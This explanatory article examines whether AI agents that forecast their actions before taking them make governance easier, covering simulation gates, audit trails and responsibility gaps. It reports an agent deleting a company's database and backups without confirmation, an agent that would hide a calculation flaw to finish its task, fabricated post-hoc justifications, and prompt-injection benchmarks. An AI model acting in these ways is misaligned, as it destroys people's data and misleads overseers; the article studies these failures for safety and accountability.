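# Do AI agents that simulate decisions before acting make governance easier or harder?

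## What it means to simulate a decision, and what is in dispute

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through software tools or machines. Some agents forecast or rehearse the result of an action before they carry it out. People can store the forecast, compare it with the outcome and use it to block the action. Engineers and researchers disagree about whether this makes governance easier, meaning whether it helps people keep agents within rules and hold somebody accountable when agents cause harm. Some say it does, because forecasts leave evidence. Others reply that evidence does not settle who is responsible for the result, and that a reassuring forecast may give false comfort.

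### Agents, chatbots and fixed programs

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents by their common features because there is no agreed definition. Agents tend to plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to produce more of it.

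A chatbot may use the same model as an agent, but a person reads its output and decides what to do with it. An agent's output goes to tools, so a line of text can become a database query, a payment or an email. A fixed program also acts on the world, but a programmer wrote its steps beforehand, and anyone who can read the code can work out what it will do. An agent works out its own steps. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, includes this in its definition of agentic systems, which keep acting towards a goal "without their behavior having been specified in advance". The paper treats this property as a matter of degree, increasing with the difficulty of the goal, the complexity of the surroundings, the system's ability to cope with surprises and how long it can work unsupervised.

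How much harm an agent can do is separate from how freely it decides. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, meaning how far it chooses its own course. An agent that follows a detailed procedure can delete every record in a database if it has permission to write to it, while an agent with wide discretion but read-only access cannot delete any.

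### Three practices that people run together

Companies test agents before release, often in a sandbox, an isolated copy of an environment in which actions have no real effects. IMDA advises them to make the test environment as close to the real one as they safely can, and to run the same tests many times, because an agent may behave differently on the same input. These tests support a general judgement about the agent, such as that it handles deletions well or tends to ignore instructions about refunds.

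Other safeguards require the agent to set out its plan and wait for a person to approve, reject or correct it. One of IMDA's case studies is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which explains complicated commands in plain language. In one sample, the explanation is that the command will make a compressed backup of a database and leave the original unchanged. An agent can describe a command's purpose in this way without calculating what the command would do in the user's system at that moment. The protection comes from the judgement of the person who reads the explanation.

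Simulating a decision means forecasting or rehearsing the result of a specific action before the agent takes it for real. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a common arrangement. The agent generates candidate actions as usual, and a world model estimates their consequences by predicting what state will follow from a given state and action. The estimate then determines whether the agent executes, revises or replaces the action. The world model may be another language model, a sandbox or a detailed software replica of a factory.

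A company can use all three practices at once, such as by showing the forecast to the person who approves the plan. But evidence that one practice works does not show that another does. An agent that passed every test before release may encounter a database unlike any in the tests, and a careful human reviewer does not make a forecast more accurate. The dispute over governance is about the simulation of single actions, along with the records and monitoring that companies build around it.

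### The deleted accounts

Suppose an employee tells an agent to delete the company's inactive customer accounts. The agent searches the customer database for accounts that nobody has logged into for two years and uses a simulator to forecast the effects of deleting them. The forecast is that storage costs will fall and no paying customer will lose service. The agent finds this acceptable and deletes the accounts. Some of them belonged to customers with open claims against the company, which another department had recorded in a separate system.

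Agents have made worse deletions without any forecast. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire database and then the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, and the agent did not ask for confirmation, as Farrant reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). The company later recovered the data. When asked, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Shavit and colleagues warn against relying on such explanations, because a model prompted to justify an action afterwards is likely to make up its reasons. A forecast that the company stored before the deletion could at least not have been made up after the fact.

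At least four parties might have to answer for the lost claims, and each has a possible defence. The employee gave the instruction but never asked for claimants' accounts to be deleted, and may never have seen the forecast. The company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. It gave the agent permission to delete, but may have done so because the product came with a safety check. The agent's provider, the organisation that supplies the system, built one that accepted a bad forecast, but did not know about the second database. The simulator's supplier provided the tool that made the forecast, but the forecast may have been correct for the data the tool had, and the supplier deleted nothing.

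Shavit and colleagues make the same point with a case in which a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer, the deployer, the user and even the airline could each have prevented this, so "every party can arguably cast blame on the other". They propose that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. IMDA specifies that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee those agents, remain accountable for what the agents do. It also lists permanent deletion of data among the irreversible actions that should wait for human approval. Each party's legal obligations vary by jurisdiction.

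The simulator adds a piece of evidence, but it also adds a fourth party to the dispute over who is to blame.

### Accountability, auditability and monitoring

Writers use the word "accountability" in many senses. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that found 113 conceptions of it in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone. Most involve a relationship between someone who gives an account and someone entitled to judge it. Schillemans, one of the scholars surveyed in the paper, divides the process into three phases: the person giving the account supplies information, the two debate it, and the person judging it reaches a verdict and may impose a sanction. Accountability therefore exists where an identifiable person or organisation must explain an outcome and bear its consequences.

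A system is auditable if it and its records give an outsider enough trustworthy evidence to reconstruct and judge what it did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the work of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends logging an agent's reasoning and rejected plans as well as its actions. Monitoring means watching an agent while it works, so that a person or another program can notice trouble and step in.

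A company can have any one of these without the other two. Take the deleted accounts again:

- The company promises to compensate every customer its agent harms, and to explain itself to any who ask, but keeps no logs and watches nothing. The claimants get their money, and an explanation that nobody can check. That is accountability alone.
- The company keeps a tamper-proof record of every query, forecast and deletion, which nobody looks at while the agent is running, and every contract disclaims liability. An investigator can trace the mistake to the second, and the claimants get nothing. That is auditability alone.
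- An alarm goes off when deletions pass a certain rate, and an operator stops the agent halfway. Half the accounts survive. The alarm system stores no history and nobody has a duty to explain the other half. That is monitoring alone.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) would reject the first of these cases. Their central claim in *Auditable Agents* is that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". The disagreement is largely about definitions. By accountability they mean the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations, which requires evidence. A company can pay without evidence, and a court or a contract can oblige it to, but it cannot give an explanation that anyone has reason to believe. Records are necessary for a good account, but they do not create a duty to give one.

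### The two positions

The most direct statement of the view that simulation makes governance easier comes from industry. In *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley argue that an agent should only propose actions. A digital twin, a software model kept in step with a real hospital, factory or power grid, should check each proposal against the current state and the rules before anything happens, then log the decision with its full context. An operator could then retrieve every decision in which a given safety limit applied, along with the alternatives the agent considered and the reason for its choice. The lead author works for XMPro, a company in the digital twin business, and the piece asserts that the approach already works in production but gives no results. Nian and colleagues, who are academics, argue more carefully for part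 of the same view, without relying on forecasting. They hold that a check which intercepts actions before they happen also produces the best evidence for later audits, because it handles the action live and can write a protected record immediately.

On the sceptical side, *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that agents act faster than people can intervene, that no one controls the whole chain of causes, and that existing legal and ethical norms fit such failures badly, so a failure is "everyone's and no one's". The paper also objects to the word "autonomous" because it draws attention away from the people who set the permissions and approved the deployment. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how an agent may predict that a change of settings will hide a flaw in a scientific calculation, and make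 the change anyway because its task rewards finishing the job. Prediction makes the agent more competent, but the agent still has no career or reputation to lose, so the threat of consequences that restrains a human operator does not restrain the agent. Whether this leaves a true responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for being held responsible, is a question for philosophers and lawyers.

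A more technical worry is that simulation can give false comfort. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes much of the benefit of imagining outcomes to restating what the agent already knew when it had to choose. If an agent picks accounts to delete using a customer table, then forecasts the effect of the deletion using the same table, it will learn nothing about claims in another system, but it will still leave a record that looks like due care.

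The two camps agree on more than their tone suggests. DeBardeleben accepts that better prediction can make agents safer, and proposes that the process that suggests an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley want the same separation. DeBardeleben also accepts much of the obvious reply that nobody punishes an autopilot and that firms can answer for their machines, but adds that a firm's liability must lead to controls and evidence before the agent acts, or it will take effect only after the damage. The two camps still disagree about how much a recorded forecast contributes to such controls and evidence.

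### Five questions that evidence can answer

The dispute involves five questions: whether the forecast is right, whether it determines what the agent does, whether outsiders can check it, whether anyone reviews it, and whether someone is held accountable for the result. Experiments can do much to answer the first three. The last two depend on how people and institutions behave around the agent.

Overall accuracy can be misleading when harm is rare. If 50 of 10,000 accounts have open claims, a simulator that predicts every account is safe to delete will be right 99.5 per cent of the time but miss all 50 accounts with claims. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures recall, the share of risky cases that a forecast catches, separately from overall accuracy. It also varies how many steps ahead the forecast must look,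 because a deletion may cause harm only when a later step needs the missing record.

A correct forecast is no use if the agent ignores it. Some designs treat the forecast as advice the agent can ignore, while others feed it to a gate, a check outside the agent that can stop an action. Zhao and colleagues add another requirement, decision faithfulness, which is the degree to which a decision depends on the forecast's content rather than just its presence. They test this by corrupting forecasts and observing how the agent's behaviour changes. If an agent becomes just as cautious after a scrambled forecast as after a sound one, the stored forecast does not explain its caution, and an auditor who reads it as the reason for the decision will be mistaken.

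Outsiders can check an agent's conduct only if its trace, the step-by-step record of what it read, predicted, decided and did, contains the necessary information. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the event. They also show that leaving out one necessary field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log holds. Suppose a company forbids deleting any account with an open claim. Unless the trace includes each account's claim status at the moment of deletion, or enough information to recover it, an auditor cannot tell from the trace whether the agent broke the rule. The trace also has to be hard to alter, because the company that keeps it may be the one under investigation.

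Reviewers may not read even an excellent trace. IMDA warns of voluminous logs and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much because it has worked well before. It suggests tracking how often human reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, since quick and constant approval can be a sign of rubber-stamping. But a careful reviewer of a very reliable agent would also approve nearly everything. Planting known errors among the requests would better distinguish rubber-stamping from justified approval.

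Whether someone answers for the result is the hardest of the five to study in a laboratory. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) offers a practical test of whether an investigator can follow the same delegated action from authorization through execution, evidence and intervention to remedy, or loses track of it among separate logs, policy pages and support queues. A customer whose claim disappeared with the account would start with the remedy and work back. Cranefield and Oren list what such a person might expect: correction of the error, compensation, a sanction for whoever was responsible, and changes that stop it from happening again. A stored forecast could help establish what went wrong, but some person or organisation would still have to restore the claim.

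## How agents simulate an action before taking it

Most designs follow the same basic loop of proposing an action, predicting its result, judging the prediction, and then executing, revising or blocking the action.

### The loop, step by step

To show where the account deletion went wrong, let *s* be the full state of the company's systems and *o* the part the agent can observe. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* for web-browsing agents, which see a page but not the database behind it.

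1. The agent observes *o* and proposes candidate actions *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃. It could delete the inactive accounts, move them to an archive or ask the employee for more detail.
2. The simulator predicts an outcome for each candidate: *p*ᵢ = sim(*o*, *a*ᵢ). Deletion will save the most storage, archiving will save some and asking will save none. No paying customer will lose service in any of the three cases.
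3. A judge, which may be a language model or a fixed rule, turns each prediction into a risk score *r*ᵢ. The company's only rule is that paying customers must keep their service, so all three candidates score zero.
4. A gate compares the risk with a threshold *τ*. If *r*ᵢ ≤ *τ*, the agent may execute the action. Otherwise the gate blocks it or the agent revises it. All three candidates pass, and the agent picks deletion because it saves the most.

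The open claims were in *s* but not in *o*, so the simulator could not predict their loss. Connecting the claims system to the agent would have fixed that. A rule against permanent deletion without approval, applied at the third step, would also have saved the claims, even with an equally incomplete forecast. Different parties may control the data, the rules and the simulator, so an investigator has to find out which step failed.

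An agent can propose and simulate actions several times before taking one. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a web agent called WAC, in which a judge gives each simulated action a confidence rating. If no action rates highly enough, WAC returns the rejected actions and the judge's reasons to the model that proposed them, and that model tries again.

A simulator may also look several steps ahead. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, distinguishes models that predict only the next state from those that chain such predictions into a longer simulation. A one-step forecast of the account deletion could be correct but miss the harm that follows.

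### Simulators and their blind spots

The easiest simulator to set up is a language model that predicts the result of an action. Gu and colleagues built an early version, WebDreamer, around OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model describes what would change on the page after each candidate click, then rates the predicted outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages several ratings and takes the action with the highest score. In tests on copies of a shopping site, a classified-ads site and a forum, it completed 23.6 per cent of tasks, against 17.6 per cent for an agent that did not predict outcomes. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the simulation and had the model rate the actions directly.

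Those scores came from 2024 models, but the design's strengths and weaknesses apply to other models too. A language model has read about enough websites to guess what an ordinary button does, but it has no such knowledge of one company's private systems. WebDreamer also did worse when it looked two or three steps ahead instead of one, because the model simulated clicks on things that would not have been on the predicted page. The simulation made tasks take two to three times as long. The ratings measured progress towards the goal, so an action could score highly and still do damage.

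A company can instead train a separate world model on records of actions and their results. Gu and colleagues trained a small model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million web interactions, and it simulated live websites almost as well as GPT-4o. They then trained it on 25,000 more examples from each of the three test sites. The success rate rose from 21.4 to 25.0 per cent on the classified-ads site but did not change on the forum, where the model had trouble processing long pages of text. A trained model predicts best when the situation resembles its training data. A company that wanted one for its customer database would have to collect examples from its own operations, and probably collect more whenever the software changed.

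A sandbox runs the action on a copy of the software, so its effects can be observed rather than predicted. If deleting an account also deletes its linked invoices, the invoices will vanish from the copy too. Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that tried out actions on copied sites, then reset them and repeated its earlier steps to return to where it had been. That agent completed 26.2 per cent of tasks, the best result of the three agents compared, but took four to five times as long as WebDreamer. Live websites cannot be reset this way, which is why the researchers turned to imagined outcomes. A sandbox also leaves out whatever its builders did not copy. If they copied the customer database but not the claims system, the test would not reveal any harm to the claims system. The copy also goes out of date, and it puts a second copy of customers' personal data at risk.

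The digital twins that van Schalkwyk and Whiteley recommend use sensors to track a real plant. Physical processes suit this kind of simulation because engineers can often check a predicted change against equations or an existing simulator, as Chu and colleagues point out. A twin might predict that opening a valve will push the pressure in a tank above its limit, but miss a leak that no sensor reports or a worker who walks into the room. Somebody also has to pay for the sensors and update the model whenever the plant changes.

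### Robots that rehearse their moves

Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory spent much of the 2010s building robots that simulate themselves. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) showed that such a robot could sometimes risk its own safety to keep another from harm. The idea was older, and in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018) Winfield credits Vaughan and Zuluaga with perhaps the first robot that avoided unsafe actions by simulating itself.

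Winfield calls the mechanism a consequence engine. It contains a model of the robot, a model of its surroundings that a tracking system keeps up to date, and a copy of the robot's control program. According to *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), the engine typically simulates about 30 possible actions, each for 10 seconds into the future, and repeats the process every half second. It runs alongside the robot's normal controller and can rule out actions or recommend others, "acting in effect as a kind of governor". *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a rule for judging the results. The robot normally avoids bumping into people, but it may bump into someone to stop them from falling into a hole if the simulation shows they are about to do so.

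In one experiment, a robot had to travel down a corridor among five others that stood in for inattentive pedestrians. When it used the engine, the chance of any of them coming within its safety radius fell to zero, though its route was slightly longer. The predictions were poorer when the other robot was also predicting. Two robots with the same engine approached each other five times, and in one run each assumed that the other would carry straight on, so both turned into the same space. In another experiment, two "people" headed for danger at once, and the robot had no rule for choosing between them. It re-evaluated its options about once a second and changed course midway in three of five trials. Winfield calls it "pathologically indecisive", although each decision followed from a forecast.

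An agent's behaviour depends on how it judges its forecasts as well as on the forecasts themselves. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a robot that helps a person, played by a second robot, choose the correct one of two buttons. For each possible action, the robot predicts where both of them will end up, then calculates how good the result is for the person, *q*ₕ, and for itself, *q*ₑ. When it maximises *q*ₕ, it points out the right button. Changing one line of code so that it maximises *q*ₑ makes it take the reward for itself, and maximising −*q*ₕ makes it steer the person to the wrong button. All three versions use the same prediction method, so an auditor who saw only the forecasts could not tell the helpful robot from the hostile one.

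### Advice and gates

WebDreamer always takes the action with the highest score, however low that score is, so it acts even if every candidate is harmful. A gate that requires a minimum score can reject them all. Zhao and colleagues compare agents that receive no forecast, agents that receive one but can ignore it, and agents whose actions are restricted based on the forecast.

Letting an agent treat a forecast as advice has some value, because the agent can overrule a false alarm that would block the action if the forecast were used as a gate. Zhao and colleagues found that giving forecasts more control over decisions did not steadily improve safety, which depends on whether the forecasts are right.

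Some designs also limit what the simulator may do. *EvoBelief* (2026) instructs the predicting model not to propose, choose or authorise actions. The model may only predict an action's outcome and assess whether the action is feasible and serves the goal. This keeps a single model from both suggesting an action and evaluating it.

### SafePred

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one example, an agent changes the computer's main version of the programming language Python to get one project running. The project works, but other software that depended on the old version breaks, and repairing it may mean reinstalling the system. A check limited to the immediate effect would probably have approved the change.

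SafePred first uses a language model to turn safety documents into a list of rules, and adds a general rule that every action must serve the task. A second language model acts as the simulator. It receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the plan, the rules and up to seven recent steps. It writes a forecast of the next screen and of the action's effect on the rest of the task, then lists any rules the action would break and explains why. A fixed function converts the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, SafePred sends the agent written guidance, the agent revises its plan, and the loop starts again, up to a set number of attempts.

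The researchers tested SafePred with a GPT-4o agent on OS-Harm, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and WASP, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions on web pages. Without protection, the agent followed the safety rules in 87.0 per cent of OS-Harm tasks and 54.8 per cent of WASP tasks. With SafePred, it followed them in 99.0 and 97.6 per cent, and it also completed more tasks. HarmonyGuard, an earlier guard that judges actions without forecasting, reached 93.0 and 92.9 per cent. With either guard, the agent took about three times as long as it did without protection. The agent proposed only one action at a time in these tests, so SafePred never had to choose between alternatives.

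There is much less evidence about delayed harm, which is the main reason to forecast. OS-Harm contained 44 tasks with long-term risks, and the unprotected agent broke the rules in only three of them. SafePred prevented all three violations. A general instruction to be safe did too, but the agent given that instruction finished only one of the 44 tasks. Chen and colleagues report that the agent with SafePred completed 35 per cent of the long-term tasks. However, that is also its completion rate for all 100 OS-Harm tasks, and the results for the other 56 imply that it completed 11 of the 44, one more than the unprotected agent. The researchers acknowledge that current benchmarks contain few delayed harms.

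### DreamGuard

Writing out a forecast before every click is slow. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, replaced the written forecast with a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the task as a fixed-length set of numbers. For each proposed action, the network predicts what the summary will be afterwards and derives two scores from it. One, *h*, estimates whether the action will cause harm immediately. The other estimates whether the whole sequence of actions is heading towards harm, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and then creates a public link. DreamGuard combines the recent history of the second score with *h* to get an overall risk, *S*, and applies a short rule:

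- BLOCK if *h* reaches a first threshold;
- HOLD if *S* reaches a second threshold, which interrupts the agent for a cautious intervention;
- PASS otherwise.

The researchers set both thresholds using recorded episodes in which nothing went wrong, so as to limit false alarms.

DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check. On held-out episodes from the benchmark it was trained on, it intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3 per cent of unsafe episodes and raised a false alarm in 3.7 per cent of safe ones. On AgentDojo, a benchmark it was not trained on, it caught 76.9 per cent of unsafe episodes and interrupted 29.4 per cent of safe ones.

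The team also ran a live test of a GPT-5.1 agent on 100 cases, 48 of them unsafe, using mock tools. With DreamGuard, 35 of the unsafe cases ended safely, compared with nine without it, and the agent completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks, compared with 49. Forecasting may explain only part of the improvement. With TS-Guard, which Lin and colleagues class as a guard that reacts to the current action, 32 unsafe cases ended safely and the agent also completed 47 harmless tasks. A test on another benchmark gives better evidence for forecasting. When DreamGuard scored the current state instead of the predicted one, it caught about as many unsafe episodes, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.8 to 25.4 per cent.

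SafePred did badly in the same live test, with 20 of the 48 unsafe cases handled safely and 35 of the 52 harmless tasks completed. A competing team ran that test, using different tasks and a different agent from those in SafePred's own tests. Even so, a company that bought a gate because it scored 97.6 per cent on one benchmark should not expect the same score in its own systems.

### The inspector's dry run

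SafePred and DreamGuard check actions that an agent has already proposed, but an inspector may want to ask about an action that the agent ought to refuse. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a way to do this, which its authors have not built. Their example is a wheeled robot that patrols a nuclear waste store, takes radiation readings and must keep a certain distance from the storage drums. The inspector picks a spot too close to a drum and asks why the robot cannot go there. The software runs the instruction through the robot's decision-making process as a dry run. The plan fails, and the robot answers that its map shows the spot to be closer to a drum than the rules allow.

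This works because the robot's high-level decisions come from explicit beliefs, goals and plans that people wrote in advance. The explanation comes from the same logic that would handle the real command. A language model asked the same question might give a plausible answer that has little to do with how it would act. However, the robot's dry run tests its rules and map and does not predict what would physically happen. If someone had moved a drum since the robot last updated its map, the robot could pass the inspection and still drive too close.

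The proposal would be useful well outside nuclear sites. Before the company let its agent act on the customer database, an auditor could have picked an account with an open claim and asked the agent to delete it as a dry run. If the agent had agreed, the company would have learned about the missing data without losing anything. Winfield suggests something similar for care robots. An elderly person could ask a robot what it would do if she fell, and the robot could run a simulation to answer her.

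### What is left for an auditor

A simulation leaves no evidence unless somebody stores it. Winfield's robots wipe their short-term memory at the end of every cycle. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* points out that a robot that stored the simulation behind an action would, in effect, store its reason for acting. It adds that the robot could also store the options it rejected, but that this would be less useful. Those options may be more useful to an auditor, because they show whether the agent rejected a safer one.

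The designs produce very different material for such a record:

| Design | Candidates | Forecast | Grounds for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebDreamer | Several per step | Short description of the changed page | Score for progress towards the goal |
| SafePred | One per attempt in the tests | Written short-term and long-term forecasts | Broken rules, explanation, risk score, guidance |
| DreamGuard | One per step | Numbers with no readable meaning | Two risk scores, but the published algorithm logs only the step and the decision |
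| Winfield's robots | About 30 per cycle | Simulated movements | Scores for the predicted outcomes |
| *EvoBelief* | One draft action | Expected result and most important unknown | Rules behind the forecast, and later whether it came true |
| Luckcuck and colleagues' proposal | The inspector's instruction | Whether the plan can run | The belief and the rule that prevent it |

Chen and colleagues publish a sample of SafePred's output. A user had asked an agent to indent some code, but an on-screen message said to stop work immediately, and the agent was about to give up. SafePred predicted that giving up would leave the screen unchanged and the task would fail. Its output also listed two broken rules, a risk score of 0.8 and an instruction to ignore the message and carry on. A reviewer with a copy of the screen could check every part of that judgement. DreamGuard's log would show only that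 the gate had stopped the agent at a certain step. DreamGuard is fast partly because it doesn't write explanations, so a company that wants both fast checks and readable reasons may have to run a slower model on the actions that matter most.

*EvoBelief* includes an entry for the most important unknown, which would have been useful in the case of the deleted accounts. A simulator with access only to the customer table could still have listed as unknown whether any of the accounts had open claims. If the company had required the gate to hold any irreversible action with an unresolved unknown, someone would have had to check the other system before the agent deleted anything.

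## Arguments and proofs about who is responsible

After the agent deletes the claimants' accounts, everyone involved might say in their defence that they did not know any claims were at risk and did not choose the deletion. Philosophers have debated for two decades whether that defence can be valid for everyone at once. A stored forecast matters to the debate because it may show that somebody did know, or should have known.

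### Knowledge and control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the problem its name. The paper starts from the common view that it is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual usually settles who meets these conditions. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who follows the manual takes over control of it and responsibility for the results. For example, people who burn down their house with a candle are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode.

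Matthias argues that machines which keep learning while in use can leave a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over what they do to be held responsible. In one example, a Mars rover chooses its route using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and estimates of how difficult each stretch was, and it falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gained on Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this particular wait. A human supervisor will not always close the gap, because the machine may have better information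 than the supervisor or act too quickly.

The argument also applies to machines that do not retrain themselves, because an agent that works out its own steps from what it finds on a web page or in a database can do things its provider could not have predicted.

Matthias dismisses statistical prediction in a footnote. Knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no errors, so Matthias thinks it does not help to settle who is responsible for an error. This seems too quick. Suppose that each of 1,000 inactive accounts has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of an open claim. The company cannot tell which customers will lose their claims, but the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. A company that knows this can hardly claim to be surprised by the harm. Simulating the deletion could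 give it even better information, because the simulation would be about these specific accounts rather than accounts in general.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four related problems. They also point out that companies and bureaucracies produced such gaps long before machines could learn. The four are:

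- A culpability gap, where everyone who contributed to a harm has a legitimate excuse. An automated car might crash in a way that its driver, its manufacturer, its software suppliers and the traffic authorities could not individually predict or prevent.
- A moral accountability gap, where people cannot explain their own decisions to each other. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
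- A public accountability gap, where public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens. When software replaces case workers, much of their discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and outside public view.
- An active responsibility gap, where the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. A manager may sincerely believe that the product's effects on privacy are somebody else's concern.

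A stored forecast would probably help most with culpability, because it can show that an excuse is false. It could also help a doctor or an official explain a decision, if it is readable and influenced that decision. It would do little for a citizen if the contractor refused to release it. It could strengthen or weaken active responsibility. A forecast of harm may remind an engineer of a duty, but an automatic check may also lead the engineer to think that the check has taken over that duty.

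### Doubts about the gap

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies to Matthias by whether the writers deny that gaps exist, accept them without much concern, or accept them and worry. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that they exist, and rejects both the pessimists who want to halt the technology and the optimists who look for ways to bridge the supposed gap.

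Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks when a responsibility gap would occur, which he defines as a case where nobody is responsible for what a system did because the system is autonomous. In his example, an engineer builds a highly autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not control the vehicle or predict its movements precisely, but almost everyone would blame her because she should have tried harder to foresee and limit the danger. They would also blame people who knowingly take a high risk or want the harm to happen. A gap could therefore arise only where everyone took proper care. Königs says that those who believe in the gap have not described conduct that would deserve blame if an ordinary machine did the damage but is blameless when an autonomous system does it, as they need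 to do.

His challenge leaves open cases in which harm happened even though everybody took care. Simpson and Müller, two philosophers whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare such cases to bridge collapses. Society accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame for a collapse, as long as the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the comparison assumes what is in question, because engineers know what counts as reasonable care for a bridge, but lawyers still disagree about whether anyone can set similar standards for AI. Simulation might help to set them. If competent companies routinely simulated irreversible actions before letting an agent take them, a company that skipped the step would find it harder to show that it had been careful.

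Königs also separates blame from the duty to pay for damage. A person may owe a victim compensation without deserving blame, and for customers who have lost their claims, the compensation may matter more. He concludes that responsibility gaps, if they exist, are not especially worrying. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. Part of this disagreement is about the definition of "gap", since Königs says in a footnote that if a gap had to be a problem by definition, he would conclude that there are no gaps. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further than Königs, arguing that people should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps.

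### What a forecast does to the excuse of ignorance

The two conditions in Matthias's paper suggest how simulation could narrow a gap:

1. People have an excuse for a harm if they could not reasonably have foreseen it.
2. Before the agent acted, it stored a forecast that described the harm.
3. A particular person could have read the forecast in time, and had a duty to do so.
4. That person could therefore have foreseen the harm, and cannot plead ignorance.
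5. The same person could have stopped the action.
6. That person therefore had both the knowledge and the control that responsibility requires.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) warns that an agent's owner may escape liability by arguing that they did not directly control or foresee the agent's specific decision. A stored forecast from the agent's simulation would undermine the claim about foresight but not the claim about control. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Under that division, a forecast by itself addresses only the epistemic kind.

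The argument holds only if the forecast is correct, someone has a duty to read it, and there is some way to stop the agent. In real cases, any of these conditions may fail.

The first case is a correct forecast that nobody read. The engineer in Königs's example deserves blame because she never tried to find out about the risks, and an employee who ignored a warning on the screen has an even weaker excuse, since reading it would have taken a moment. But this depends on how many forecasts there were. Winfield's robots simulate about 30 actions every half second, or 216,000 forecasts an hour, and nobody can have a duty to read them all. In such a system, it is more important to decide how to handle the forecasts that people don't read. A company could automatically block any action predicted to cause serious harm, or send only those forecasts to a person. If it stored them all and did neither,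 whoever approved that arrangement would be responsible, not an operator who missed the right line in the log.

A wrong forecast can have the opposite effect to the one the argument describes. In the case of the deleted accounts, the employee can produce a record showing that the company's own software found nothing wrong. Without the simulator, the employee might have had to explain why nobody checked for open claims. Now the employee has an excuse, and how good it is depends on whether it was reasonable to trust the simulator. An investigator would want to know which databases the simulator could read, how many harmful actions it had missed in tests, and whether the company had told the employee about either.

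It also matters whether the simulator tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the calculation for AI models that write software and other models that check it. For a particular situation *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the builder makes an error and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checker misses it. If the two models fail independently in any given situation, the overall chance that an error gets through is

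E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*),

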